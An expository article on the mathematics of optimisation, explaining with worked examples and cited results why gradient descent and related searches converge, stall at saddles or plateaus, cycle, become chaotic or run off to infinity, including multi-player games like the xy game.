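# Why a search for the best solution can get stuck, circle or wander without end

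## What it means for a search to stop, circle or wander

Optimisation is the mathematics of finding the best member of a set of candidates ranked by a single number. That number, the *objective*, might be the length of a delivery route or the error of a neural network on its training examples. Below, a smaller objective is always better, since maximising a quantity f is the same as minimising −f.

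Trying every candidate fails once there are more than a few numbers to adjust. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) show this in *Mathematics of Data Science* by counting the points needed. A hundred points cover the interval from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.01, but the same spacing in a five-dimensional cube takes 10¹⁰ points. A large neural network has billions of numbers to adjust.

A search by small steps starts at one candidate, tests those nearby, moves to a slightly better one and repeats. This avoids the work of testing every candidate. But each move depends only on nearby candidates, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that the search will reach the best one, or that it will settle on any candidate.

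### The landscape and the step

The *landscape* is a picture of the objective as height over the space of all candidates. With one adjustable number it is a curve, and with two it is hilly terrain. With a million, nobody can draw it, but the algebra still works.

The *gradient* at a point lists the slopes along every coordinate, and it points in the direction of steepest climb. *Gradient descent* moves the other way:

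new x = old x − η × (gradient at old x)

The number η is the *step size*, or learning rate in machine learning. Because η multiplies the gradient, the same η gives longer moves on steeper ground. Theorists often study the limit of infinitely small steps, called *gradient flow*, which resembles a drop of thick syrup sliding downhill with no momentum. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of the field, Minsky (1961) saw the great virtue of such methods as the fact that the effort of finding the steepest direction grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates.

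Gradient descent does not move from a point where the gradient is zero. Such a point is called a *critical point*, and it need not be a minimum. To tell the kinds of critical point apart, we need the *curvature*, which measures how fast the slope changes along a direction. The parabola f(x) = 5x² has slope 10x, so its curvature is 10 everywhere. In several dimensions, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian matrix, a table of second derivatives, records it, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the landscape's principal axes. At a minimum, no direction has negative curvature.

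A *saddle* is a critical point from which the function rises in some directions and falls in others, like the origin of x² − y². A search that starts on the line y = 0 converges to this saddle. If it starts a millionth of a unit off the line, it escapes slowly. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies y by 1.2, so y needs 76 steps to grow to 1. Saddles matter because they far outnumber minima in many high-dimensional landscapes. A *plateau* is a region where the slope is zero or close to it.

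The minimum a search finds depends on where it starts. The curve x⁴ − 2x² + 0.4x has two valleys, separated by a low hilltop at about x = 0.10. The deeper valley has its minimum near x = −1.05, at a height of −1.41, and the shallower one has its minimum near x = 0.95, at −0.61. Gradient flow from any point to the right of the hilltop leads to the shallow minimum, and those points make up that minimum's *basin of attraction*.

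### One parabola, four step sizes

The landscape is only half the story, since the same search on the same curve can settle, flip or explode depending on η. On f(x) = 5x² the gradient is 10x, so a step takes x to x − 10ηx. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 10η, and this one number decides everything. From a start at x = 1:

| Step size η | Multiplier | Successive positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
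| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | smooth approach to 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | shrinking oscillation around 0 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | endless flipping |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | blow-up |

With η = 0.25, the position is more than 57 units from the minimum after ten steps. With η = 0.1, the multiplier is zero, so a single step reaches the minimum.

For a parabola of any curvature λ, the same regimes occur at step sizes below 1/λ, at 1/λ, between 1/λ and 2/λ, and above 2/λ. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1990), in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, worked them out for a simple neural network. They also showed that when curvatures differ, the steepest direction limits the step size and the flattest determines how long the search takes, so the number of steps grows with the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues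 (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate the danger of too large a step with a bowl whose two curvatures are 20 and 1. At a step size of η = 0.09, the search converges. At η = 0.11, it still converges along the gentle direction but diverges along the steep one, so it diverges overall.

Parabolas are a special case, though, because their slope increases at a constant rate. On a parabola, the search flips endlessly only when η is exactly 2/λ. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) analyses symmetric one-dimensional bowls whose walls rise less steeply than a parabola's. In these bowls, when the step size is too large, the search ends up jumping between the same two points on opposite sides of the minimum from almost every starting point.

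The curve √(1 + x²), for example, has a curvature of 1 at the bottom, so its critical step size is 2. With η = 4, twice that size, a search that starts at x = 1 goes to −1.83, then 1.68, −1.76 and 1.72, approaching a permanent alternation between −1.73 and 1.73. The slope never exceeds 1, so no move can be longer than 4 and the search doesn't diverge. According to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), neural networks also don't diverge where the behavior on a parabola suggests they would.

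### Five fates

A search that runs for ever can meet one of five fates:

- It approaches the best point, as on the parabola with η = 0.05.
- It approaches a minimum that is only locally the best, like the shallow valley near x = 0.95.
- It slows to a crawl on a plateau.
- It *cycles*: it stays within a bounded region but never approaches a single point, whether or not it repeats itself exactly.
- It runs off to infinity.

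A search can cycle even in a simple landscape. Meng, Orvieto and Cao (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, studied a standard method for fitting a yes-or-no classifier. Its objective is *convex*, which means that a straight line between two points of the graph never dips below the graph, so the landscape has no false valleys. If λ is the largest curvature at the solution, a step size below 2/λ guarantees convergence for a search that begins close enough. Meng and colleagues proved that this guarantee does not extend to searches that begin farther away. With one adjustable number, any step size below 1/λ converges from every start, but for each step size between 1/λ and 2/λ they could construct a dataset on which gradient descent can fall into a stable cycle. With more adjustable numbers, this can happen even below 1/λ.

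The reason must lie away from the solution, where the curve bends more sharply. If L bounds the curvature everywhere, a step size below 2/L lowers the objective at every move (*Optimization with First Order Algorithms*, 2024), so the search can never return to an earlier point.

Meng and colleagues also found that a sequence of period doublings, in which each cycle gives way to one twice as long, starts at the critical step size. In many systems such a sequence ends in *chaos*, which is bounded motion where tiny differences in the starting point grow until the paths are unrelated.

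A search can run off to infinity in two very different ways. On the parabola with η = 0.25, the steps grow and the objective rises rapidly. The steps can also shrink while the objective keeps improving, as happens on the curve e⁻ˣ, which falls towards zero but never reaches it. With η = 1, a search on this curve that starts at x = 0 has reached only about 13.8 after a million steps, and it is still moving.

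All five fates describe what a search does in unlimited time, but we can only watch it for a limited number of steps. Suppose a search with η = 0.01 starts at x = 1 and has to come within 0.01 of the minimum. This takes 44 steps on 5x², but about 125,000 on x⁴, which is almost flat near the minimum. Someone who checked the second search after a few thousand steps could easily conclude that it had stopped.

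### What exactly converges

Much disagreement about whether a search "converges" arises because the word can mean three different things: the value of the objective approaches the lowest possible value, the gradient shrinks to zero, or the position approaches one particular minimiser. Besançon and Le (2026) distinguish these in *On the Iterate Convergence of AdaGrad for Generalized Smooth Convex Optimization*. For a smooth objective, convergence of the position implies the other two. The converse is false. For example, a search on e⁻ˣ can bring both the value and the gradient towards zero while the position goes to infinity.

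In a weaker sense, the value converges if it stops changing, whether or not it has reached the best value. The search that flips between x = 1 and x = −1 on the parabola converges in this sense, because the objective is 5 at both points. But the best value is 0, and the position never settles. A flat line on a chart of the objective is therefore poor evidence that a search has found a solution.

General guarantees for landscapes with many valleys mostly concern the value and the gradient. If the step size is below 2/L and the objective is bounded below, the value converges. According to *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026), a small enough step size also ensures that any point the search keeps returning arbitrarily close to is a critical point. There may still be several such points, or none. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Revisited* (2024) makes the same point about the noisy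 version of gradient descent common in machine learning, where the position may fail to converge even though the value does, and paths can escape to infinity. *Optimization with First Order Algorithms* requires an additional assumption about the shape of the landscape around its critical points to guarantee that the search converges to a single point.

Someone who only needs low error can accept a drifting position. But in statistics the position is often the answer, because the fitted numbers estimate something real. Besançon and Le give this as one reason to care about the stronger notion.

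### Four ways to have no solution

People say that a problem has no solution in at least four different situations.

The objective may have a lower bound that candidates can approach but never reach, as e⁻ˣ approaches zero when x grows. This happens in training a yes-or-no classifier if some setting gets every training example right, because scaling up that setting's confidence always reduces the objective further. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) states that, for such data, the objective can get arbitrarily close to zero but no setting reaches it.

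A search can converge even when its requirements contradict each other and no solution exists. For example, no number is both at least 1 and at most 0. A search that repairs one requirement at a time jumps between 0 and 1 forever, but one that minimises the sum of the squared violations converges to ½, which violates both requirements by the same amount.

Several objectives may have no joint optimum. For example, (x − 1)² is lowest at x = 1 and (x + 1)² is lowest at x = −1, and every number in between is a compromise. When each objective belongs to a player who controls only their own choice, theorists usually look instead for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Searches with several objectives can circle even when an equilibrium exists.

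A solution may also exist but take too long to find. Minsky observed that blind enumeration will eventually solve any well-defined problem that has a solution, but that this helps very little. Following every path through a game of chess would involve some 10¹²⁰ move choices, too many even for a computer built from every particle in the galaxy.

A problem can also have many solutions. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that a convex objective has no minimisers, exactly one, or infinitely many, because if two different points are both lowest, so is every point on the line segment between them. A non-convex objective can have any number of minimisers, so it may be unclear which one a search will reach.

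### Minsky's troubles with hill-climbing

Most of these difficulties were familiar by 1961, when Minsky described the "troubles with hill-climbing". He maximised, so his peaks correspond to valleys here. One trouble is the false peak, a local optimum that is not good enough. For really difficult problems, Minsky thought the greater trouble was finding any significant peak at all, though many people saw false peaks as the main obstacle to machine learning. He attributed this second trouble to the "Mesa Phenomenon", in which a small change to the candidate usually makes either no difference or a very large one. The landscape then consists mostly of flat areas separated by cliffs, and small steps produce "much aimless wandering without compensating information gains".

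Minsky's example was a program by Friedberg for writing 64-instruction programs for a simulated computer. It rewarded individual instructions that had appeared in successful attempts. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. Minsky attributed this partly to mesas, since changing one instruction at a time is too small a step.

Later accounts often add ridges, which Minsky's passage does not mention. *Computational Intelligence* (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 1998) lists them with foothills and plateaus. *The ridge problem* (Yuret, 1997) explains that if a long, narrow ridge runs diagonally and the search can change only one coordinate at a time, it has to zigzag towards the top in many tiny moves. Allowing diagonal moves helps in two dimensions, where there are 8 directions to try, but in n dimensions the number of directions is 3ⁿ − 1,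 which soon becomes too large to try them all.

Minsky's suggested remedy for mesas was to change which candidates count as neighbours. Whether a point is a trap depends on the available moves as well as the objective, so a search that is stuck under one set of moves may have an easy route to a better solution under another.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether a given search will stop, circle or wander is very uneven. Proofs are certain, but they apply only to objectives that satisfy their assumptions, and some concern how long a search must take rather than where it ends. Physicists can calculate the number and type of critical points in random landscapes simple enough to solve, but real problems are not random in that way. Simulations let a researcher vary the number of solutions directly and observe how a solver performs, but only for a limited time and on problems of limited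 size.

Experiments on neural networks involve systems that people use, but the landscape is unknown. Tests of AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, are even further from the mathematics, because an agent that repeats the same failed repair looks like a cycling search but may not be descending any fixed objective. The most speculative material concerns goal-directed machines, which are systems whose actions can be predicted well by assuming that the machine chooses them to bring about some outcome. The evidence about these machines is mainly toy models and argument.

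## Proofs about a single objective

### A gully that never ends

In 1944 the logician Haskell Curry described a surface on which steepest descent goes round a circle for ever. The height is zero on the unit circle and positive everywhere else. Outside the circle, a gully spirals inwards, making infinitely many turns. A search that starts in the gully follows it and keeps returning arbitrarily close to every point of the circle without converging to any of them. *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions* (Mahony, Absil and Andrews, 2004) quotes Curry's description and gives an explicit formula for a surface on which the same thing happens, the "Mexican hat".

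The hat's gully lies inside the circle and winds outwards. If r is the distance from the centre and θ the angle, the height inside the circle is

f = e^(−1/(1 − r²)) × [1 − a sin(θ − 1/(1 − r²))], where a = 4r⁴ / (4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴)

The height is zero on and outside the circle. Because a is less than 1, the bracket is always positive, so every point inside the circle has a height above zero. Every point on the circle is therefore a best solution, but the search does not settle on any of them.

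Gradient flow that starts on the curve θ = 1/(1 − r²) stays on it. The sine is zero and the cosine is one everywhere on this curve, so the ratio of the flow's angular speed to its radial speed is 2r/(1 − r²)², which is the derivative of 1/(1 − r²) with respect to r. As r approaches 1, θ grows without limit. The path has circled the origin about 8 times by r = 0.99 and about 80 times by r = 0.999.

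The value still converges. The height along the path is e^(−θ), so each full turn divides it by about 535. The search travels an infinite distance, nearly 2π per turn, while descending less than 0.4 in total. The value must converge on any surface whose height has a lower bound, because gradient flow changes the height at a rate of −|∇f|², where |∇f| is the length of the gradient. This rate is never positive, and a quantity that never increases and has a lower bound must converge.

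The circling is also extremely slow. Near the rim, each turn takes about 535 times as long as the one before, and ten turns take around 10²⁷ units of time, so on a computer the search would seem to have stopped.

Haraux and Jendoubi (2018) prove in *The convergence problem for dissipative autonomous systems* that, for two kinds of objective, every bounded path of gradient flow converges. If the objective has a single adjustable number, the path can't turn back, so it must converge if it is bounded. If the objective is convex and has a minimiser, the path never moves farther from any minimiser, so once it comes close to one, it stays close.

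A search with momentum, which keeps some of its earlier speed, can also circle without end. Haraux and Jendoubi take a hat-shaped function f on which gradient flow circles and form the new objective f − |∇f|²/2. A search with momentum and friction can follow the same spiral path on this new objective.

### Łojasiewicz's inequality

The Mexican hat causes trouble because it is so flat at the rim. Every derivative is zero there, so the Taylor series (the infinite polynomial that the derivatives define) gives a height of zero nearby, but the true height just inside the rim is positive. A function that equals its Taylor series near every point is *analytic*. Polynomials, exponentials, sines and their sums, products and compositions are analytic.

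In the 1960s Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved an inequality about analytic functions. Near any critical point x*, there are constants c > 0 and μ between 0 and 1 such that

|∇f(x)| ≥ c |f(x) − f(x*)|^μ

So the ground can be nearly level only where the height is already very close to its value at x*. On the parabola x², the slope is 2|x|, which is twice the square root of the height, so c = 2 and μ = ½. On x⁴, the slope is 4|x|³, so c = 4 and μ = ¾. On the Mexican hat's spiral, the slope near the rim shrinks in proportion to the height, so the inequality would need μ = 1 and fails for every smaller exponent.

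Łojasiewicz used the inequality in 1984 to show that bounded gradient flow on an analytic function reaches a single point. The paper appeared in French in the proceedings of an Italian workshop, and Mahony and colleagues report that it attracted wider attention only in the 1990s. The proof is short:

1. A bounded path must keep returning close to at least one point x*. Measure heights from f(x*), so that the path's height z falls towards zero.
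2. Gradient flow moves at speed |∇f|, and the height falls at the rate |∇f|². So the height falls at the rate |∇f| × speed.
3. By the inequality, this is at least c z^μ × speed.
4. The quantity z^(1−μ) therefore falls at a rate of at least (1 − μ)c × speed. The factors of z have cancelled.
5. Adding up over all later time, the distance still to travel is at most z^(1−μ) / ((1 − μ)c).

The final bound is finite, so the path has finite length and must converge. The inequality holds only in some neighbourhood of x*, so we must also show that the path stays there. The path comes arbitrarily close to x* at arbitrarily small heights, so at some moment its remaining length is too short for it to leave the neighbourhood again.

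The bound is exact for x². At x = 3 the height is 9, and the formula gives √9 / (½ × 2) = 3, which is the distance to the minimum.

The exponent μ also determines how fast the search converges. According to Haraux and Jendoubi, the distance to the limit shrinks exponentially if μ = ½. If μ is larger, the distance shrinks at least as fast as t^(−(1−μ)/(2μ−1)). For x⁴ this rate is 1/√t, so a search on that curve takes much longer than one on a parabola.

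Other problems can arise when a function is infinitely differentiable but not analytic. Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, proved that a local minimum of such a function may be unstable, so a search that starts very close to it can still move away. For analytic functions, the stable points are exactly the local minima. Gruen (2024), in *Non-Sufficiency of Smoothness in the Gradient Conjecture*, constructed a smooth surface on which the path converges but spirals round its limit for ever. Its angle at distance r from the limit is log(log(1/r)), so a full turn that starts at r = 0.37 ends at about r = 10⁻²³³. On an analytic function, a convergent path always approaches its limit from a definite direction.

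Haraux and Jendoubi give a family of Mexican hats and conjecture that its members come as close as desired to the analytic class. If they are right, no weaker smoothness condition of this type would exclude the spiral, but other kinds of condition can. Krzysztof Kurdyka extended Łojasiewicz's result to "definable" functions, a broad class whose members cannot oscillate infinitely often within a bounded region. Josz (2023) remarks in *Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures* that seemingly all objectives used in practice are definable, including those of deep neural networks.

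### From the flow to finite steps

A search on a computer takes steps of finite length, and it can fail to converge even when every step lowers the objective. Take f(x) = x² − (x² − 1)²/10, which has a minimum at x = 0. With a step size of 1, gradient descent from x = 1.1 goes to −1.0076, then 1.0015, then −1.0003. The value of f falls at every step, but the search keeps jumping between points ever closer to 1 and −1. Each step is about two units long, while the decrease in f per step shrinks toward zero.

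Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in the journal paper of the same title as their talk, excluded this by requiring each move to earn its length:

f(old x) − f(new x) ≥ σ × |∇f(old x)| × (length of the move), for some fixed σ > 0

They also required the search to stay where it is if the objective's value does not change. Under these two conditions, Łojasiewicz's argument works with sums in place of integrals, so on an analytic objective the search either converges to one point or runs off to infinity.

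For gradient descent, the first condition depends on the step size η. Suppose L bounds the curvature everywhere. A move has length η|∇f| and lowers the objective by at least η(1 − ηL/2)|∇f|². Dividing this decrease by the slope and the length gives σ = 1 − ηL/2, which is positive exactly when η is below 2/L. In the example above, the curvature at the minimum is 2.4, so the guarantee covers only step sizes below 0.83.

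Many objectives have no global bound L on their curvature, because it grows without limit away from the centre. On x⁴, gradient descent with η = 0.01 converges from any start within 7.07 of the minimum and diverges from any start farther away. Josz proves a result for definable functions that doesn't need a global L. If gradient flow stays bounded from every start, then for any bounded region of starts there is a step size small enough that every gradient descent path from that region has finite length. The converse also holds.

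The remaining task is to show that the flow stays bounded, which for some models can be done with a conserved quantity. On the objective (uv − 1)², gradient flow changes u² and v² at the same rate, so u² − v² stays constant. The product uv also can't move farther from 1 than it was at the start. Together, these two facts imply that u and v stay bounded. *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (2018) uses conserved quantities of this kind to prove convergence for neural networks whose layers only multiply by matrices.

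### Saddles

The results so far guarantee only a critical point, which may be a saddle. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016), Jason Lee and colleagues considered objectives whose saddles are all *strict*, meaning that each has negative curvature in at least one direction. They showed that, with probability 1, gradient descent from a random start with a small enough constant step size either converges to a local minimiser or decreases the objective without limit.

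Close to the saddle, each step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, which exceeds 1 if λ is negative. Any displacement in such a direction grows, so a search can reach the saddle only if it has none. The starting points that meet this condition form a surface with zero volume, like the line y = 0 for the saddle of x² − y². The Stable Manifold Theorem, a standard result on dynamical systems, extends this result from straight lines to curved surfaces. Those surfaces still have zero volume when traced backwards through earlier steps.

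Later work widened the result. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers several related methods, such as block coordinate descent, which adjusts one group of numbers at a time. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) allows saddles that form a continuum. It also makes clear that avoiding saddles doesn't by itself prove that the search converges. Convergence needs a separate proof, for instance one using Łojasiewicz's inequality.

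Gradient descent can converge to a saddle from a large share of nearby starts if the saddle is not strict, meaning that no direction has negative curvature. The function x² + y³ has such a saddle at the origin. With a small step size, gradient descent converges to it from every nearby start with y > 0, which is half of all nearby starts, even though the function falls without limit as y becomes more negative. Josz notes that some linear neural networks also have saddles that are not strict.

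Even when gradient descent eventually escapes a saddle, it can take a long time to do so. Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2017 that the number of steps it needs to get past a series of saddles can grow exponentially with the dimension, even from an ordinary random start.

A simplified example shows how the delay builds up. Suppose the search has to pass several saddles in turn, each with its own escape coordinate. Near a saddle, that saddle's escape coordinate doubles at every step, while the coordinates needed for later saddles halve. If every coordinate starts at 2⁻¹⁰, leaving the first saddle takes 10 steps. By then the second coordinate has shrunk to 2⁻²⁰, so the second saddle takes 20 steps, the third takes 40, and thirty saddles take more than ten billion in total. Small random nudges prevent this because they keep the later coordinates from shrinking below the size of the nudge.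 Du and colleagues point out that gradient descent with such nudges needs only polynomially many steps.

### Cycles and chaos from large steps

When the step size exceeds 2/L, even analytic, convex objectives lose their guarantee. Consider logistic regression on the smallest contradictory dataset: the input x = 1 appears twice, once labelled +1 and once −1. There is a single weight w, and the classifier answers +1 more confidently the larger w is. The objective is lowest at w = 0, where the classifier is undecided, and one step of gradient descent is

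new w = w − (η/2) tanh(w/2)

The curvature is greatest at w = 0, where it equals ¼, so the critical step size is 8. With η = 12, a search starting at w = 1 moves to −1.77, 2.48, −2.59 and 2.57, and approaches a permanent cycle between −2.58 and 2.58.

In this tiny dataset, the global limit 2/L and the local limit 2/λ are equal, where λ is the largest curvature at the solution. They can differ in other datasets, such as one that Meng and colleagues consider, which has n − 1 copies of one example and a single opposite example. For n = 100, 2/L is still 8 but 2/λ is about 202.

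To build their stable cycles below 2/λ, they first choose a dataset on which the search moves towards zero from the right in several steps, overshoots to the negative side and then jumps back almost to its starting point. They then add a term with a sharp bend at zero, which strengthens the push from the negative side and closes the loop. Additional training examples can supply this bend, because a logistic loss looks like one from far enough away.

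It's unclear how often this happens with ordinary data. On two real datasets, Meng and colleagues ran half a million steps from each of 1,024 random starts at every step size, and saw no clear cycle until η reached 2/λ. Above 2/λ, the outcome can depend on the start. On 12 random examples with η = 35, a search from large weights ended in a cycle of two points, and a search from small weights ended in a cycle of eight.

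For one non-convex objective, the limit on the step size is known exactly. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, studied ½(u·v − y)², where u and v are lists of numbers, u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and y is a fixed target. With S = |u|² + |v|² at the start, the critical step size for almost every start is the smaller of 1/|y| and

8 / (S + √(S² − 16y(u·v − y)))

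If u and v are single numbers, both starting at 2, and y = 1, the formula gives ⅔. Here is what happens near this value:

| Step size η | First positions of u (v is the same) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6650 | 2, −1.99, 1.93, −1.55, −0.10 | converges to u = v = −1 |
| 0.6655 | 2, −1.99, 1.95, −1.68, 0.36 | converges to u = v = 1 |
| ⅔ | 2, −2, 2, −2, 2 | flips for ever |
| 0.6700 | 2, −2.02, 2.15, −3.06 | blows up |

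Changing the step size by less than a thousandth sends the search to the opposite solution. A small change in the starting point has a similar effect. Liang and Montúfar proved that every neighbourhood of a start on the boundary of convergence, however small, contains starts that lead to solutions of every possible size and others that lead to the saddle at the origin. So even an extremely precise measurement of such a start would not let anyone predict which solution the search reaches. They also found cycles of every length.

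They then added a *regularisation* term, a common penalty on large u and v. The boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge became a fractal, with detail at every scale. They estimate that a curve capturing the boundary's shape has dimension 1.249. The objective is a polynomial in both versions, so the disorder doesn't come from a rough landscape, and all of it disappears when the steps are small enough.

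### When the best value is out of reach

The second branch of Łojasiewicz's theorem, in which the path runs off to infinity, is common in practice. It occurs in logistic regression when the data are *separable*, meaning that some setting of the weights gets every training example right. The weights then grow for ever, as x does when we minimise e⁻ˣ.

Their direction settles, however, and a classifier's answers depend only on that direction. Meng and colleagues recount that Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and that Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that this holds for any step size. An overly large step can make a search jump back and forth across a minimiser at a finite distance, but a search cannot overshoot a minimiser at infinity.

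A small example shows why the direction settles, and how slowly. Suppose there are two weights and two examples, both labelled +1, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2). When an example is safely on the right side, its logistic loss is almost exactly e^(−margin), where the margin is the classifier's score for it. The objective is then close to e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), and gradient flow from zero has an exact solution:

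w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t)

Both weights grow without limit. Their ratio w₂/w₁ approaches ½, so the two margins, w₁ and 2w₂, grow at about the same rate. If one margin falls behind, its example has the larger loss and so the stronger pull. The ratio is 0.65 at time 100, 0.55 at time 10⁶, and still 0.525 at time 10¹².

This kind of search is hard to classify as stuck or wandering, because its weights never converge but its answers stop changing fairly early.

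### When constraints conflict

The perceptron rule, an early method for training classifiers, makes a limited number of corrections on separable data and then stops for good, whereas gradient descent on the logistic objective would keep enlarging the weights. The rule processes one example at a time and changes the weights only when it misclassifies one. It then adds the input to the weights if the label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1.

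On contradictory data it never stops. Take again the input x = 1 with both labels, and let the classifier answer +1 if w is positive and −1 otherwise. Start at w = 0 and present the examples in turn:

1. The label is +1 and the answer is −1, so w becomes 0 + 1 = 1.
2. The label is −1 and the answer is +1, so w becomes 1 − 1 = 0.

The search is back where it started, and the weight alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In this order every answer is wrong, although any fixed weight would be right half the time.

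The logistic search on the same data can settle at w = 0 because each step adds the pulls of both examples, which cancel at that point. The perceptron rule applies each pull in a separate step, so they never cancel.

The *perceptron cycling theorem*, which Minsky and Seymour Papert presented in their 1969 book on perceptrons, generalises one part of this example. For any finite set of examples, however contradictory, the weights stay within a fixed bound. This is plausible because the rule makes a correction only when the current weights give the wrong answer, and that correction points at right angles to the weights or partly back against them. The hard part of the proof is showing that many sideways corrections can't add up to unlimited growth.

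If all the inputs are whole numbers, the weights can take only finitely many values within the bound, so a search that takes the examples in a fixed order must eventually repeat itself exactly. With other inputs, it may wander within the bound without ever repeating.

### How typical objectives fit the assumptions

Spiral paths are probably a minor concern in practice. Mahony and colleagues observe that descent methods converge to single points in practice and that counterexamples are "very few and far between". The assumption that the search stays bounded is much more troublesome. Josz points out that many theorems take it for granted, yet an everyday problem with separable data can violate it. *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients* (Patel and Berahas, 2024) goes further, stating that objectives from data science violate both this assumption and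 the assumption that a global L exists.

It is also unclear what a typical objective looks like. *Some iterative algorithms on Riemannian manifolds and Banach spaces* (2025) treats objectives with at most countably many critical points, and describes this as the generic situation. A bounded search then converges if its steps shrink to zero and all its accumulation points are critical points, because drifting forever would require a continuum of critical points.

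But a model with more adjustable numbers than training examples is not generic in this sense. Rebjock and Boumal (2023) explain in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* that the model's perfect fits usually form a continuous surface, just as the solutions of uv = 1 form a curve. If the objective curves upwards in every direction that leads off the surface, Łojasiewicz's inequality holds near it with μ = ½, and a search that comes close enough converges quickly to one point on the surface instead of drifting. The Mexican hat also has a continuum of solutions, but it doesn't meet this condition because its curvature across the rim is zero.

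*Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (Ibragimov and Jentzen, 2026) proves one of the most general results for neural networks. It covers gradient descent, momentum methods and Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each weight separately. Every bounded search by any of these methods converges to a single critical point if the network is built from analytic functions and the step size shrinks in proportion to n^(−ν), where n is the step number and ν is above ¾ and at most 1. The step sizes add up to infinity, so their shrinking alone can't stop the search.

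Their conditions exclude much ordinary training. ReLU, a popular building block that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a kink and so is not analytic. The theorem also assumes exact gradients over all the training data, while most training estimates them from small random batches. The guaranteed convergence is slow. The bound on the remaining error in the objective shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + 2^(−ν) + … + n^(−ν)), and after a million steps that sum is about 14 if ν = 1 and less than 125 for any permitted ν. The limit may be any critical point, and the theorem does not show how high or low the objective's value is there.

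## Proofs about several objectives pursued at once

The convergence proofs for a single objective rely on that objective falling as the search moves. But if two parts of a system pursue different objectives, a step that lowers one objective can raise the other, and there may be no quantity that falls at every step. The search can then circle even in very simple examples, whereas circling with a single objective requires a specially built surface or an overly large step.

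Many machine learning systems pursue several objectives at once. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), for instance, one network produces artificial images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, so when either improves, the other's task gets harder.

### The xy game

Suppose one player chooses x to minimise xy, while another chooses y to minimise −xy. The game is *zero-sum*, since whatever one player gains, the other loses. Its only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0. If y is not zero, the first player can lower xy without limit by changing x, and if x is not zero, the second player can likewise lower −xy by changing y.

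If both players follow gradient flow, x changes at the rate −y and y changes at the rate x. The squared distance from the centre, x² + y², then changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. The players therefore circle the equilibrium at a constant radius, completing a lap every 2π units of time.

Finite steps make things worse. If both players move simultaneously with step size η, then

new x = x − ηy and new y = y + ηx

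Squaring and adding these gives (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. Shrinking step number t to size 1/t keeps the total growth in squared distance below 3.7-fold, but the angles still add up to infinity, so the players circle for ever.

These moves are not the steepest descent of any single function. If (y, −x) were a gradient, its first component would change with y at the same rate as its second changes with x, but the rates are 1 and −1. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, identify this as the fundamental difference between learning alone and learning against others. Several learners moving together can follow periodic orbits, which are impossible under gradient flow on one objective.

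Joint gradient flow can produce any smooth motion. If coordinate i is to move at rate gᵢ, which may depend on all the coordinates, it can be controlled by a player whose loss has slope −gᵢ along that coordinate. Integrating −gᵢ along the coordinate gives such a loss. So a theorem about all games of this kind is also a theorem about all smooth dynamical systems, including chaotic ones.

Even when joint descent does settle, it may settle in the wrong place. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that it can converge to points that are not Nash equilibria, and that it almost surely avoids some points that are. Two small games show how:

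- One player minimises −x² − 4xy − 2y² and the other minimises its negative. Gradient flow spirals into the origin from every start. But at the origin the first player is at the *top* of its own curve, −x², and would gain by moving either way. The second player's reactions keep pushing x back.
- One player minimises x²/2 + 2xy and the other y²/2 + 2xy. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, because each player's best choice is zero when the other's is zero. But gradient flow makes the difference x − y grow exponentially, so only starts with x = y exactly lead there.

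### Looking ahead, and averaging

Several small changes to the update rule keep the players from spiraling outward in the xy game. In an *extragradient* step, both players make a trial move, measure their gradients at the resulting point, then go back and use those gradients for the real move. An *optimistic* step uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which estimates the next gradient without a trial move. A simpler change is to have the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first's new position.

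Here is what these rules do in the xy game with η = 0.1, starting at a distance of 1:

| Rule | Effect on the squared distance | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | multiplies it by 1 + η² per step | 1.64 |
| Alternating | keeps the players on a fixed ellipse | between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Extragradient | multiplies it by 1 − η² + η⁴ per step | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | multiplies it by about 1 − η² per step | 0.61 |

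The improvement is slow. Extragradient needs more than 900 steps to bring the distance down to 0.01.

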